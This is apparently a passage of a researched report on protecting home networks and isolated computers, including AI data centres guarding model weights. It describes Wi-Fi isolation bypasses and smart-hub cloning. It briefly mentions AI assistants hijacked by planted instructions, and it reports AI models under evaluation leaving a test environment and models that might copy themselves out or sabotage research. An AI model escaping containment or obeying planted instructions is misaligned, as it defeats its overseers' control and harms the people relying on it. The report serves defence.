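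Operation Highland is consistent with ESET's findings, because ESET counted only malware with an offline channel. But it shows why the meaning of "air-gapped" matters. Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading in 2021 that USB drives were "the one and only point of entry ever observed" into air-gapped networks. An owner who wrongly believes that a segmented network is air-gapped could take that statement as a reason to guard only the USB ports.

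The Hacker News reports that in similar earlier attacks, Velvet Ant turned network equipment made by F5 into internal command servers and hid a backdoor in Cisco switches. Each time defenders found the group, it moved to equipment they monitored less closely.

### Attacks that nobody has seen

The main objection to ESET's comparison is that it covers only discovered attacks. ESET accepts this, and calls the lack of reports from air-gapped computers "a significant blind spot" that delays the discovery of new toolsets.

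Attacks on isolated networks can take years to become public. SecurityWeek notes that researchers first described USBStealer publicly in 2014, nine years after the date of its earliest known sample. ESET published its account of the Belarus attack five years after it took place. Most toolsets seemed to stop operating soon after researchers exposed them, but SecurityWeek notes that they may have continued undetected because the antivirus software on isolated computers was out of date.

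The blind spot also makes some attacks easier to miss. A connected toolset infects an online computer, where security products can find it, and ESET saw much of GoldenJackal's activity on such a machine. An attacker on site leaves traces only on the isolated computer and the drive. An attack using a covert signal would leave traces on the isolated computer and perhaps on a phone or a small hidden receiver. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against covert signals than against remote attacks by some other route.

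The Vault7 leaks revealed tools that security companies had not found. ESET included three of these toolsets in its study, and all three used USB drives. This is some evidence that undiscovered toolsets resemble the known ones, but it comes from a single leak that covers only a few years.

Another reason to expect USB drives to dominate is that an attacker who has used one to infect an isolated computer can usually bring data out the same way, far faster than by a covert signal.

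ESET advises defenders to block the techniques that known malware has used before turning to those that nobody has been caught using, though it does not rule out the latter. Controlling USB drives would have disrupted all 17 toolsets, whereas protecting computers against stray radio emissions would have stopped none of them. USB controls would also remove one way of installing the malware needed to send a covert signal.

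## Protecting homes and offices from their own devices

Few homes or small offices have an air-gapped computer. Their laptops are online and share a network with televisions, cameras and perhaps a robot vacuum, so security advice usually starts with moving these other devices to a separate network. Many routers offer a guest network for this, with its own Wi-Fi name and password. Many also have a setting called client isolation, which stops devices on the same network from communicating with each other.

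Either measure, if it works, closes the network route from a hijacked device to a laptop. Separation would have kept the webcam in the Akira attack from reaching the victim's file server. Kimwolf's operators could reach a living-room photo frame through a proxy on a visitor's phone, and separation would stop that too. But a vacuum on a guest network still takes commands from its maker's servers, so the DJI flaw would have exposed the same floor plans. Its camera and microphone also still work.

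### Whether Wi-Fi separation holds

Client isolation is not a standardised part of Wi-Fi, so each manufacturer builds its own version. Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 products in *AirSnitch*: five home routers, two open-source router systems and four business devices. They switched on the guest network and client isolation wherever a product offered them. The attacker was already on the Wi-Fi, as a hijacked vacuum or a visitor's phone would be, and tried three main ways around these protections.

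A Wi-Fi router gives each device a private key for its own traffic, but usually gives all of them the same key for messages meant for everyone. An attacker with this shared key can put a message for one laptop inside a broadcast and send it directly over the air. The router can't block the message because it never handles it.

Another method, gateway bouncing, goes through the router. Every message carries a hardware address for the next device on its path and an internet address for its final destination. Many products check only the hardware address when they enforce isolation, so an attacker can send a message with the router's hardware address and the laptop's internet address, and the router forwards it to the laptop.

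In port stealing, the attacker joins the Wi-Fi under a laptop's hardware address. The router updates its record of where that address is and starts sending the laptop's incoming traffic to the attacker. The attacker can divert the laptop's outgoing traffic with a similar trick, using the router's own address.

Client isolation within a single network failed on all 11 products. Guest networks did better. On seven products, an attacker on the guest network could send messages to a device on the main network, and on six the attacker could intercept main-network traffic. Only the two open-source systems, DD-WRT and OpenWrt, and two Ubiquiti routers blocked both attacks. DD-WRT and OpenWrt did so because they run the guest and main networks on separate internal switches.

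On a Netgear router, the full attack took about two seconds, and the victim, who was watching a YouTube video, noticed no significant lag. The team also tested two university networks with permission. From the open guest network, they intercepted traffic bound for their own device on the staff network, and the university's equipment sent it over the guest network unencrypted.

Even with these results, an attacker would still need a flaw or a password to break into a laptop. Interception reveals less than it once did because most websites encrypt their traffic, but Zhou and colleagues cite Google figures showing that 6 percent of pages loaded on Windows and 20 percent on Linux are unencrypted. Office systems on a local network are more likely to send data unencrypted.

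The test setup also differed from an ordinary home network. The team ran each router as an access point behind another gateway, and a router that is also the gateway may behave differently. In the performance tests, the attacker used a PC with an add-on Wi-Fi adapter. The paper reports no attack from a hijacked household device, whose Wi-Fi chip might not allow all of these tricks.

Cisco, which made one of the business devices, replied that client isolation is a "localized feature rather than a comprehensive security boundary" and that the researchers' settings might not follow best practice. That is a fair point about an office with a network administrator, but it is less persuasive for home routers, whose makers advertise guest or client isolation to people who will never change the detailed settings.

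The paper's most dependable remedy is to put the guest network in a VLAN, a virtual network that the equipment keeps separate from others on the same cables. The team confirmed that this blocked its attacks on one TP-Link access point. Only a few of the tested products seemed to support VLANs without extra work, so this remedy suits a small office with some technical help better than a household.

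Manufacturers have begun to release fixes. LANCOM added an option to give each device its own broadcast key. Sophos (2026) rated the problem as medium severity for two series of its access points and published a workaround. CyberInsider's *D-Link releases security fixes to address AirSnitch Wi-Fi attack threat* reports that D-Link released a partial fix for its M60 router in April 2026. The D-Link DIR-3040, which failed every test in the study, will get no fix because D-Link no longer supports it, so its owners can only replace it.

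A guest network is still worth using. It is free, it kept intruders out on four of the 11 products, and on the others it forces an intruder to do more than connect to the laptop. That extra work will get easier, though, because the researchers have published their test code.

### Devices that trust everyone on the network

Separation matters more if devices obey any machine on the same network, as the TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet did. A small study, *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025), suggests that better-known products may also check identity too loosely. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested two smart plugs, a bulb, two cameras and a Samsung hub after pairing them with a phone app. Each device kept accepting the proof of identity from its first pairing for as long as they tested it, at least 48 hours for the cameras and 72 for the others,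 even after the router was restarted.

The researchers then recorded commands on the network and resent them from a different machine. The resent commands worked every time on the plugs and the bulb, and 90 percent of the time on the hub. The cameras accepted 80 percent of changes to their settings and 60 percent of requests to start a video stream. If these results are right, a visitor with the Wi-Fi password could record a command and repeat it later.

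There is reason for doubt, though, because encrypted connections normally reject a copied message. According to the paper, the devices encrypted their traffic and the team did not decrypt it. Ganiuly and colleagues do not explain how their copied messages got through or report how many commands they replayed. The study is a reason to test these products again, but it does not prove that a stranger can control them.

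### Matter and the departing guest

Matter is an open standard that lets smart-home products from different manufacturers work together. Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung support it, and the industry alliance behind it reported in 2024 that Matter products were in millions of homes. It requires encryption and checks that new devices are genuine, so it avoids many weaknesses of older products. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, October 2026) describes what someone could do after spending a few hours alone in a home that uses Matter.

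In a home that uses the Matter smart-home standard, the controller, usually a hub, creates a secret root key when the owner sets it up. It uses this key to sign a certificate for each device that joins, and the devices trust any machine with a certificate signed with that key. They cannot distinguish between two machines that have the same certificate and private key, so someone who copies the controller's keys can load them onto a small computer hidden in the house and use it as a second controller.

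The researchers built a test home with an open-source controller, a commercial controller, a commercial plug and bulb, and several development boards. An exposed USB port on the commercial controller gave access to its stored settings, which included the root key in plain text. The open-source controller's root key was in a settings file. The team also copied that controller's working memory in 35 seconds, searched it for about 12 hours, and found another of its private keys.

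Taking keys from the plug required opening its case and reading a memory chip, which took about 20 minutes and did no damage. The plug held its own private key but not the root key, so a thief who opened only the plug could impersonate it but would need the controller to take over the home.

A copy of the controller, running on a Raspberry Pi, could command every device in the test home, including ones the team added after making the copy. Copies of the plug and other devices fed false readings to the real controller. The researchers also placed a box between the real controller and the devices to read and change the traffic. This raised the average response time from 9.4 milliseconds to between 18 and 20, too small a delay for anyone to notice.

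The study is good evidence that these products did not protect their keys, but weaker evidence about Matter products in general, because the team examined one commercial controller and opened one commercial plug. The team also captured the open-source controller's memory with software it had installed there, rather than with the physical memory attack that a visitor would need. Nino and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate how many products are vulnerable. They describe a skilled attacker with a particular interest in one household, such as a controlling partner, a landlord or a short-term guest.

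The hidden box has to stay on the home network. Changing the Wi-Fi password should therefore cut off a box that connects by Wi-Fi, although the attacker would still have the keys. Setting up the hub from scratch creates a new root key, which should make the stolen one useless once the owner has added every device again. The researchers tested neither step.

They propose four other remedies, also untested:

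- Tie each key to physical features of one chip, so that a copy does not work on other hardware.
- Encrypt stored keys, or keep them in a secure chip.
- Make controllers and devices check each other regularly, and stop owners from overriding a failed check. At present controllers do not have to prove that they are genuine, and several, including Google Nest, let the owner admit an uncertified device.
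- Scan the home network for machines that behave like hidden copies.

The first and third could become part of the Matter standard. Manufacturers and owners would have to adopt the others separately.

The attack targets locks, plugs and sensors rather than laptops, but a hidden computer on the home network would also give an attacker a way to probe laptops.

### What only makers can fix

Owners could not have prevented the worst failures in vacuums and other robots by changing settings at home. They could not see that servers at DJI and SharkNinja failed to check whether users owned the devices they were accessing, and only the companies could add those checks. Similarly, only the maker can replace a shared password, such as Yarbo's, with a separate credential for each device.

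Manufacturers also decide whether a device accepts only signed updates. Neither the BadCam webcams nor Ecovacs' vacuums checked that new firmware was genuine. Installing every update gives an owner little protection if the device will also install an attacker's firmware.

Outsiders found all of these flaws, so makers also need a working way to receive reports. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that 28 percent of 75 makers of popular connected devices had no contact for security reports that was easy to find. Makers can also be slow to act on the reports they receive. SharkNinja had the researcher's report for months before it corrected its servers.

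### The law in Britain

The United Kingdom began enforcing minimum security rules for connected consumer products on 29 April 2024. Under the UK government's *Regulations*, manufacturers must not use universal default or easily guessed passwords. They must also publish a way to report security problems and the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too. The rules exempt laptops and most tablets, medical devices, smart meters and car chargers.

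The password rule addresses the kind of failure found in Yarbo's machines. The other two require makers to publish information, not to change the product. A company can comply by announcing a short support period. None of the three rules covers server checks or signed updates, so the DJI and Shark flaws could both have existed in a product that met all three.

The UK law seems to have had some effect on whether manufacturers provide a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports annual checks of popular manufacturers around the world since 2018. The share with a channel rose from 9.7 percent in the first year to 24 percent in 2023, then to 35.6 percent in 2024, when the law took effect, and 40.5 percent (199 of 491) in 2025. Only 136 of the 491 also told researchers when to expect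 a reply, which the UK rules require.

Much of the 2025 increase came from removing companies from the list. The researchers dropped 35 that had stopped selling connected devices or whose websites no longer worked, and their figures suggest that almost none of these had a reporting channel. If the 35 had stayed, about 38 percent of the companies listed would have had one. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers new to the list had a channel.

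British shops provide better evidence that the law itself made a difference. Panesar and colleagues looked at the makers of up to 15 popular connected products at each of 15 retailers. At three British retailers, every maker had a reporting channel. At all 15 retailers, more than 60 percent of makers had one, compared with 40.5 percent of manufacturers overall, probably because the best-selling products come from larger companies.

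The other two rules are harder to assess. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned a survey of manufacturers before the law took effect (*Cyber security of consumer IoT*, 2024). Only 33 of 394 took part, partly because some feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. Of those that did, 52 percent already met the password rule for all their products, but only 27 percent had published update periods for all of them. There seems to be no later survey of passwords for comparison.

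*How long will your smart tech last?*, from the consumer group Which?, reports that within days of the law taking effect, almost a quarter of smart brands had no public update policy, and some offered only a year of support. In a separate check of televisions, washing machines and other products, the group approached 119 brands and found that hardly any promised updates for close to the product's expected life.

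Cheap products sold through online marketplaces did far worse. *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, from Which?, examined 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells in the law's first two days. It judged that 248, or 88 percent, broke the rule on update periods: 68 of 100 on Amazon, 98 of 100 on eBay and all 82 on Temu. Most of the products had no brand, so they had no company website on which to publish a policy.

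The law does not treat marketplaces as retailers, so they have little responsibility for what their sellers offer. Temu told Which? that it would require sellers to prove that they comply. The Which? check is now more than two years old, and it measured published policies, not whether anyone could hack the cameras. Still, the loophole matters because unbranded devices are the least likely to have anyone who will fix them.

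Manufacturers that break the rules risk fines of £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to DSIT. There is little public sign of enforcement. The regulator, OPSS, lists its published enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected devices, though it may have acted informally. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government was still collecting businesses' views for an interim review of the law.

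### Europe, the United States and other countries

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further than the British rules. According to Panesar and colleagues, it requires manufacturers to handle reports of flaws and involve the authorities, even for consumer products, and gives retailers and distributors duties too. Some of its basic requirements were due to take effect in 2026. The researchers expect it to considerably increase the number of companies with a channel for reporting flaws, but their latest figures are from 2025, too early to show this effect. They estimate that at 2025's rate of progress, all manufacturers would have one by about 2040.

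The United States has relied more on labels than on mandatory requirements. Its Federal Communications Commission has a cybersecurity labelling programme for connected devices, which Compliance & Risks' *A New Era of Product Cybersecurity* (2026) lists among voluntary schemes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* (March 2026) noted that US rules, unlike those elsewhere, largely lacked definite deadlines. A label can help a careful buyer but does not remove an insecure product from sale. Australia has chosen mandatory requirements and published security rules for smart devices in 2025.

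### Steps for a household or small office

Careful buying avoids some problems. Which? advises caution with unknown brands and with identical-looking products sold under several names, and suggests reading the negative reviews first. It also recommends finding out how long the maker will provide updates. When support ends, an owner can often disconnect an appliance from the Wi-Fi and keep using it manually.

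The table ranks the steps by the evidence for them, from those that would have stopped known attacks to those supported only by laboratory work.

| Step | Pathway it closes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unplug unofficial Android TV boxes, and remove apps that share the home's internet connection | Strangers entering the home network through a rented connection | Strong. Kimwolf spread this way, though reports describe no break-ins to laptops |
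| 2. Replace factory passwords, and use a different password for each device account | Strangers logging in to a device | Strong. Spies entered through office devices with factory passwords, and Ecovacs blamed reused passwords for its hijacked vacuums |
| 3. Update computers, routers and devices, and disconnect those that no longer get updates | Known flaws in any of them | Strong. One of the office devices lacked an update, and Check Point's route from a lamp to a computer needed an unpatched one |
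| 4. Put devices on a guest network, or in an office on a VLAN, away from computers and shared files | A hijacked device attacking a computer | Mixed. It would have blocked Akira's webcam, but Zhou and colleagues got messages past the guest barrier on seven of 11 products |
| 5. Keep devices with cameras or microphones out of rooms used for confidential work | Spying on screens, papers and conversations | Moderate. Strangers have taken over vacuums in people's homes, but there is no known theft of computer data this way |
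| 6. Disconnect AI assistants from locks, windows and other devices they don't need to control | Planted instructions in emails and invitations | Moderate. The attacks worked on products in everyday use, but only in researchers' own homes and accounts |
| 7. After a guest or tenant leaves, change the Wi-Fi password, and set up the smart-home hub again if you suspect tampering | A hidden copy of the hub | Weak. Nino and colleagues showed the attack in one test home, and nobody has tested this remedy |

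## Protecting isolated computers, including those that hold AI models

The steps for a household assume that its computers stay online. An isolated computer has no network route to close, so its owner mainly has to control the objects that come near it. The latest official American advice on drives is NIST's two-page guide, *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), which covers operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. Staff still take drives to these computers, for example to update firmware or to copy log files for a specialist to read elsewhere.

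### Drives, ports and updates

The simplest protection is to carry fewer drives to and from isolated computers, because each trip gives an attacker a chance to get malware in or data out. NIST advises organisations to prohibit portable storage unless they have authorised particular staff to use it for a particular purpose.

Organisations should also buy their own drives and treat all others as untrusted. This would have kept out the drives that a Japanese prefecture passed to the army, although an organisation could still buy a counterfeit. NIST suggests labelling each drive with its permitted users, purpose and network. A drive that stays on one network cannot carry anything between online and isolated computers, which GoldenJackal's malware relied on drives to do. Staff should reformat a drive before reusing it in a different environment, although this removes files but not altered firmware.

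Many sites use a scanning station, a separate computer that checks each drive for malware. NIST recommends scanning drives before and after use, and using a separate approved computer when the target machine cannot run a scanner. The first scan stops known malicious files from reaching the isolated computer. The second can reveal that the isolated computer is infected, because the drive comes back with something new on it. Scanners miss malware they don't recognise, and because every drive passes through the station, an infected station could spread malware to the whole site.

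NIST also recommends checking a file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents. If the hash on arrival differs from the one the sender calculated, the file was changed on the way. The check does not help if the supplier's file was malicious from the start, or if an attacker could change the sender's hash as well.

Staff who only need to bring files in can use a write-protected drive, which the isolated computer can read but not change. Malware might still get in, but it could not save stolen documents to that drive. This would have hampered most of the espionage tools that ESET studied. The drive has to be genuine and enforce the protection in hardware, since malware could undo a software setting.

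Disabling or blocking USB ports keeps out both stray drives and devices that pose as keyboards. An organisation can disable ports in the computer's settings or block them with locks, glue or a locked cabinet. Where some ports must stay open, NIST advises restricting which devices and programs the computer accepts, switching off autorun, and setting an alert for when someone connects a drive. A log of each drive's serial number, who used it and when would also help an organisation trace an infection without examining hundreds of computers, which the Japanese army had to do.

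Software updates fix security flaws in an isolated computer, but each trip to carry them in could also bring in malware. A sensible compromise is to install updates on a fixed schedule, and sooner when they fix flaws in how the computer handles files, shortcuts or USB devices. Flaws that an attacker can exploit only over the internet are less urgent on a computer that isn't connected.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that attackers might disrupt an important service so that staff connect an outside device to an isolated system to repair it. The report's strictest set of measures forbids such a connection even during a critical failure.

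### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, sends data over a cable in one direction, which replaces some of the trips people would make to carry data by hand. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no change to the software can reverse the flow. Because the receiving computer cannot confirm that a message arrived, the sender repeats the data or adds extra bits that let the receiver repair errors.

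A one-way gateway blocks either incoming or outgoing data, depending on which way it points. A factory can point one outwards so that engineers receive readings from its machines but nobody can send the machines commands through it. Malware already inside could still send data out through the gateway. An owner who wants to protect secrets can point one inwards so that updates arrive and no data leaves through it, but a malicious update would arrive too. Installing one gateway in each direction recreates a two-way connection, which an attacker with malware on both sides could use.

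A computer behind a one-way gateway is not strictly air-gapped, because a cable connects it to another network. But the gateway blocks traffic in one direction more reliably than a firewall does, because the block does not depend on settings that an administrator could get wrong.

### Secure rooms

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms built to a directive called ICD 705. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules for AI data centres. It requires the walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The room has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Alarms cover every entrance, and someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

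Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and staff must remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment. This removes the phones, smartwatches and other receivers that most covert channels need. It also prevents people from photographing screens. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi would be banned even if it had no camera.

RAND recommends removing parts such as cameras, speakers, and sound and Wi-Fi hardware from the computers. A computer without a speaker cannot play ultrasonic tones for a watch to pick up. The computers should also not share a room with untrusted devices, or stand in view of a window or beside a thin wall that borders a less secure space.

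Metal shielding around the room blocks radio waves in both directions, which would hinder Guri's processor signals and the radio commands that Staat and colleagues sent through concrete. Separate power equipment prevents an outsider from reading a computer's activity from the mains. Temperature is harder to control, because the room needs cooling and someone outside may operate the cooling system. Thiergart and colleagues list isolating shared power and cooling systems among their unresolved questions.

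Shielding also protects computers that have no malware on them. RAND describes a CIA operation that used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine. It also describes researchers who recovered decryption keys from electrical signals outside a room, using equipment that cost $3,000. ESET found that no known attacker had crossed an air gap with a covert signal, but that finding concerned malware, so it does not count against shielding for this purpose.

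### Why AI developers face the same problem

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

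Weights are also hard to keep in one place. During a long training run, developers regularly save the unfinished model so they can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a portable copy of the model.

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. These range from phishing and bribery to a military takeover of the building, and include carrying malware into air-gapped networks on USB drives, leaving infected devices where staff will find them, and reading stray signals. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

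| Level | Attackers | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only in ways that make copying difficult; search the premises for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Keep the weights on physically separate machines; limit outgoing data in hardware; remove USB ports or glue them shut |
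| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network; supervise everyone who has access |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND concluded that achieving security level 5 (SL5) was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

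### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026. Contributors included security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design.

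It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to spend. It is mainly intended for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so isolating the models would hurt its business less.

The proposed SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network, but it can cover several buildings, including offices in other cities. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The draft does not settle whether a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker even with this protection.

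This network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the computers that train or run the protected models. Each enclave must stay within one building and run only code that the organisation has tested and signed. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively there. Experiments that the models design run elsewhere in the SL5 Network, in confined environments with few privileges.

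The enclaves are network segments with an unusually strict boundary, and their protection depends on how well that boundary works. Thiergart and colleagues call them "air-gapped subnetworks", but this uses the term loosely, because code enters the enclaves from the wider network and the model's answers leave them.

The main protection at this boundary is a physical limit on how much data can leave per second. The draft also adapts the scanning station to incoming data, which must wait in a physically separate area while software checks it for material meant to manipulate AI systems, such as poisoned training data or planted instructions. People review whatever the software flags. Isolation alone would not stop these attacks, because the material does its damage after staff have brought it in. The draft acknowledges that existing detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated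 attackers.

### What a limit on outgoing data protects

Limiting outgoing data can protect an AI model because its weights are large. For Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND suggests that all outgoing connections together should carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. A thief who used the whole allowance unnoticed would need 20 years to copy the model. A stolen password or an unknown software flaw would not speed this up, provided that the hardware enforces the limit and no other route exists.

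The margin is smaller than it looks, because a thief may not need the complete file. Models can still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to give dangerous capabilities. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the time the thief in the example needs to two years. The developer could restore the original margin by cutting the speed to about 1,270 bits per second, which is not much faster than the best covert channels in laboratory tests.

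A limit can easily be set too high, as RAND's example for SL3 shows. RAND proposes that researchers should be able to take out less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year in total, but then suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model.

A limit of this kind barely protects short secrets, since an encryption key would still get out in a fraction of a second. A stolen key could also expose the weights. The SL5 draft requires transfers too large for the connection to travel on encrypted disks, so someone who stole a disk and obtained its key would have the model. The draft therefore requires the AI chips to keep keys in a separate secure store that the rest of the computer cannot read.

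Some research methods are also short enough that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give them away, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The report identifies 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting it. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

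A thief can also try to imitate a model by training another on its answers, a method called distillation. A limit of fifty gigabytes would still allow roughly eight billion words of plain text to leave, enough for a very large collection of answers. A developer would therefore need to monitor the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive to legitimate work. The arithmetic partly supports both sides. RAND estimates that a person cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, so the limit in the example would supply enough text for more than 100 people to read continuously. But without compression it allows only about 400 tokens (pieces of words) per second, which a few dozen AI agents writing at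 once could use up.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the limit, though they do not give a figure for it. A company could remove a model's written reasoning before sending its answer, or summarise results inside the enclave. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside carry it out. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company will need other controls if its models are not much larger than the output it has to send.

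### Gaps in the existing standards

In July 2026 NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for the security of AI data centres. The draft compares these sites with the supercomputers used in science, for which NIST already has guidance, and identifies the differences.

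AI data centres are more exposed to the outside because many serve customers, collect data from external sources and share equipment among several organisations. Companies also increasingly train one model across several sites, which gives attackers a chance to intercept the traffic between them. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the speed of data entering and leaving, but they do not recommend a particular limit or require an air gap.

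They also report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians at an isolated site therefore have to keep bringing in replacement parts, many of which contain firmware. A procedure designed for an occasional USB drive would have to handle a constant stream of equipment.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to other work, so it omits most of the controls for a secure room. The public could comment on it until 25 September.

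The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had reached a similar conclusion in February. It found that widely used security standards, including NIST's general catalogue of controls, were not designed for AI training. They do not cover checkpoints adequately, and outside classified settings they rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. Monitoring tools made for offices may also fail to keep up with the traffic between AI chips.

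The think tank recommends adapting existing standards instead of writing new ones. The SL5 draft takes this approach by adding requirements to NIST's catalogue. Neither analysis measures how well any AI company protects its models. Both identify missing guidance, but a company may have stronger controls than the published standards require.

### Tested controls and expert judgment

Among these controls, those on USB drives have the best support, because known attackers have repeatedly used USB drives to reach isolated computers. The support for most AI-specific controls comes from calculations and expert opinion.

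| Control | Evidence for it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer drives, approved drives and no autorun | All 17 toolsets that ESET studied used USB drives, and many relied on shortcut or autorun files | No published comparison of sites with and without these rules |
| Scanning stations | Scanners detect known malware | The Japanese army's virus checks missed an infection |
| Lists of allowed devices | They block ordinary unknown drives | Brocker and Checkoway made a camera pass for an approved keyboard |
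| Disabled ports | In a small test, they stopped a visitor's drive at two government offices | Staff may accept the same file another way |
| One-way gateways | The hardware has no means of sending data backwards | Malicious files can still travel in the permitted direction |
| Bans on personal devices | Experiments have used phones and watches as receivers | How consistently people obey |
| Shielding | Spies and researchers have read stray signals from uninfected machines | How much shielding an AI data centre needs |
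| Limits on outgoing data | The transfer times follow from simple arithmetic | Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft reports a trial at an AI company |

RAND's levels largely summarize expert opinion. For each method of attack, its researchers collected estimates of how feasible it was for different attackers and chose a rough middle value. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

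Owners can test some of these measures. Operators of many classified American networks regularly try to send data to the internet from computers that should have no connection to it. One expert told RAND that such networks experienced about 300 unintended communications a year, though it is unclear whether the figure refers to one network or many. Even so, it is a good reason to check an air gap repeatedly after installing it.

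Secure rooms also need outside checks. A government agency normally approves an intelligence facility, but under the SL5 draft, a company's own security officer could approve its rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-approval would provide meaningful assurance.

### Whether AI research can work behind an air gap

The main objection to air-gapping AI models is that many AI companies make money by giving customers online access to them, which an air-gapped model cannot provide. RAND makes an exception for models in commercial use even at SL5. That exception leaves a copy of the same weights on a connected system, so isolating the other copies protects against fewer attacks, because a thief needs only one copy.

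Isolation would also slow research. Engineers often change code and immediately see the result, which the SL5 draft forbids inside the enclaves. RAND notes that much of the software for debugging models or studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. Training across several sites might become impossible, because the enclaves cannot exchange large amounts of data over a network. The draft's speculative alternative is to carry disks between sites once a day.

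Suitable chips are also lacking. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that protect a model's weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and manufacturers do not design such features to withstand physical attacks. If the rules prove unworkable, a company might adopt a weaker version and still call it an air gap.

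The main reason for isolation is the harm a single theft could do. A developer can repair a broken server but cannot make a state or criminal group give up a copied model. Each connection also gives attackers another place to look for flaws. The intruders in Operation Highland needed only a chain of such connections.

Isolation could also contain AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as threats, but their draft has no measures designed specifically for such models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left a test environment that allowed one connection. A true air gap would have no such connection, though people would still need some way to receive the models' output.

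A company could keep older and less capable models online and reserve the strictest protection for those it uses only internally. For flexible work on the weights, RAND suggests a room with no external connections, where engineers can run any code but cannot bring storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising but expensive and difficult to expand to many people. The SL5 Task Force wants construction to begin years in advance so that the room is ready when the company needs it.

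An air gap is most practical for a model that the developer does not sell. For models that serve customers, RAND recommends developing secure hardware with a narrow interface designed for AI. Such hardware would have to run the model and return its answers without letting the weights out.
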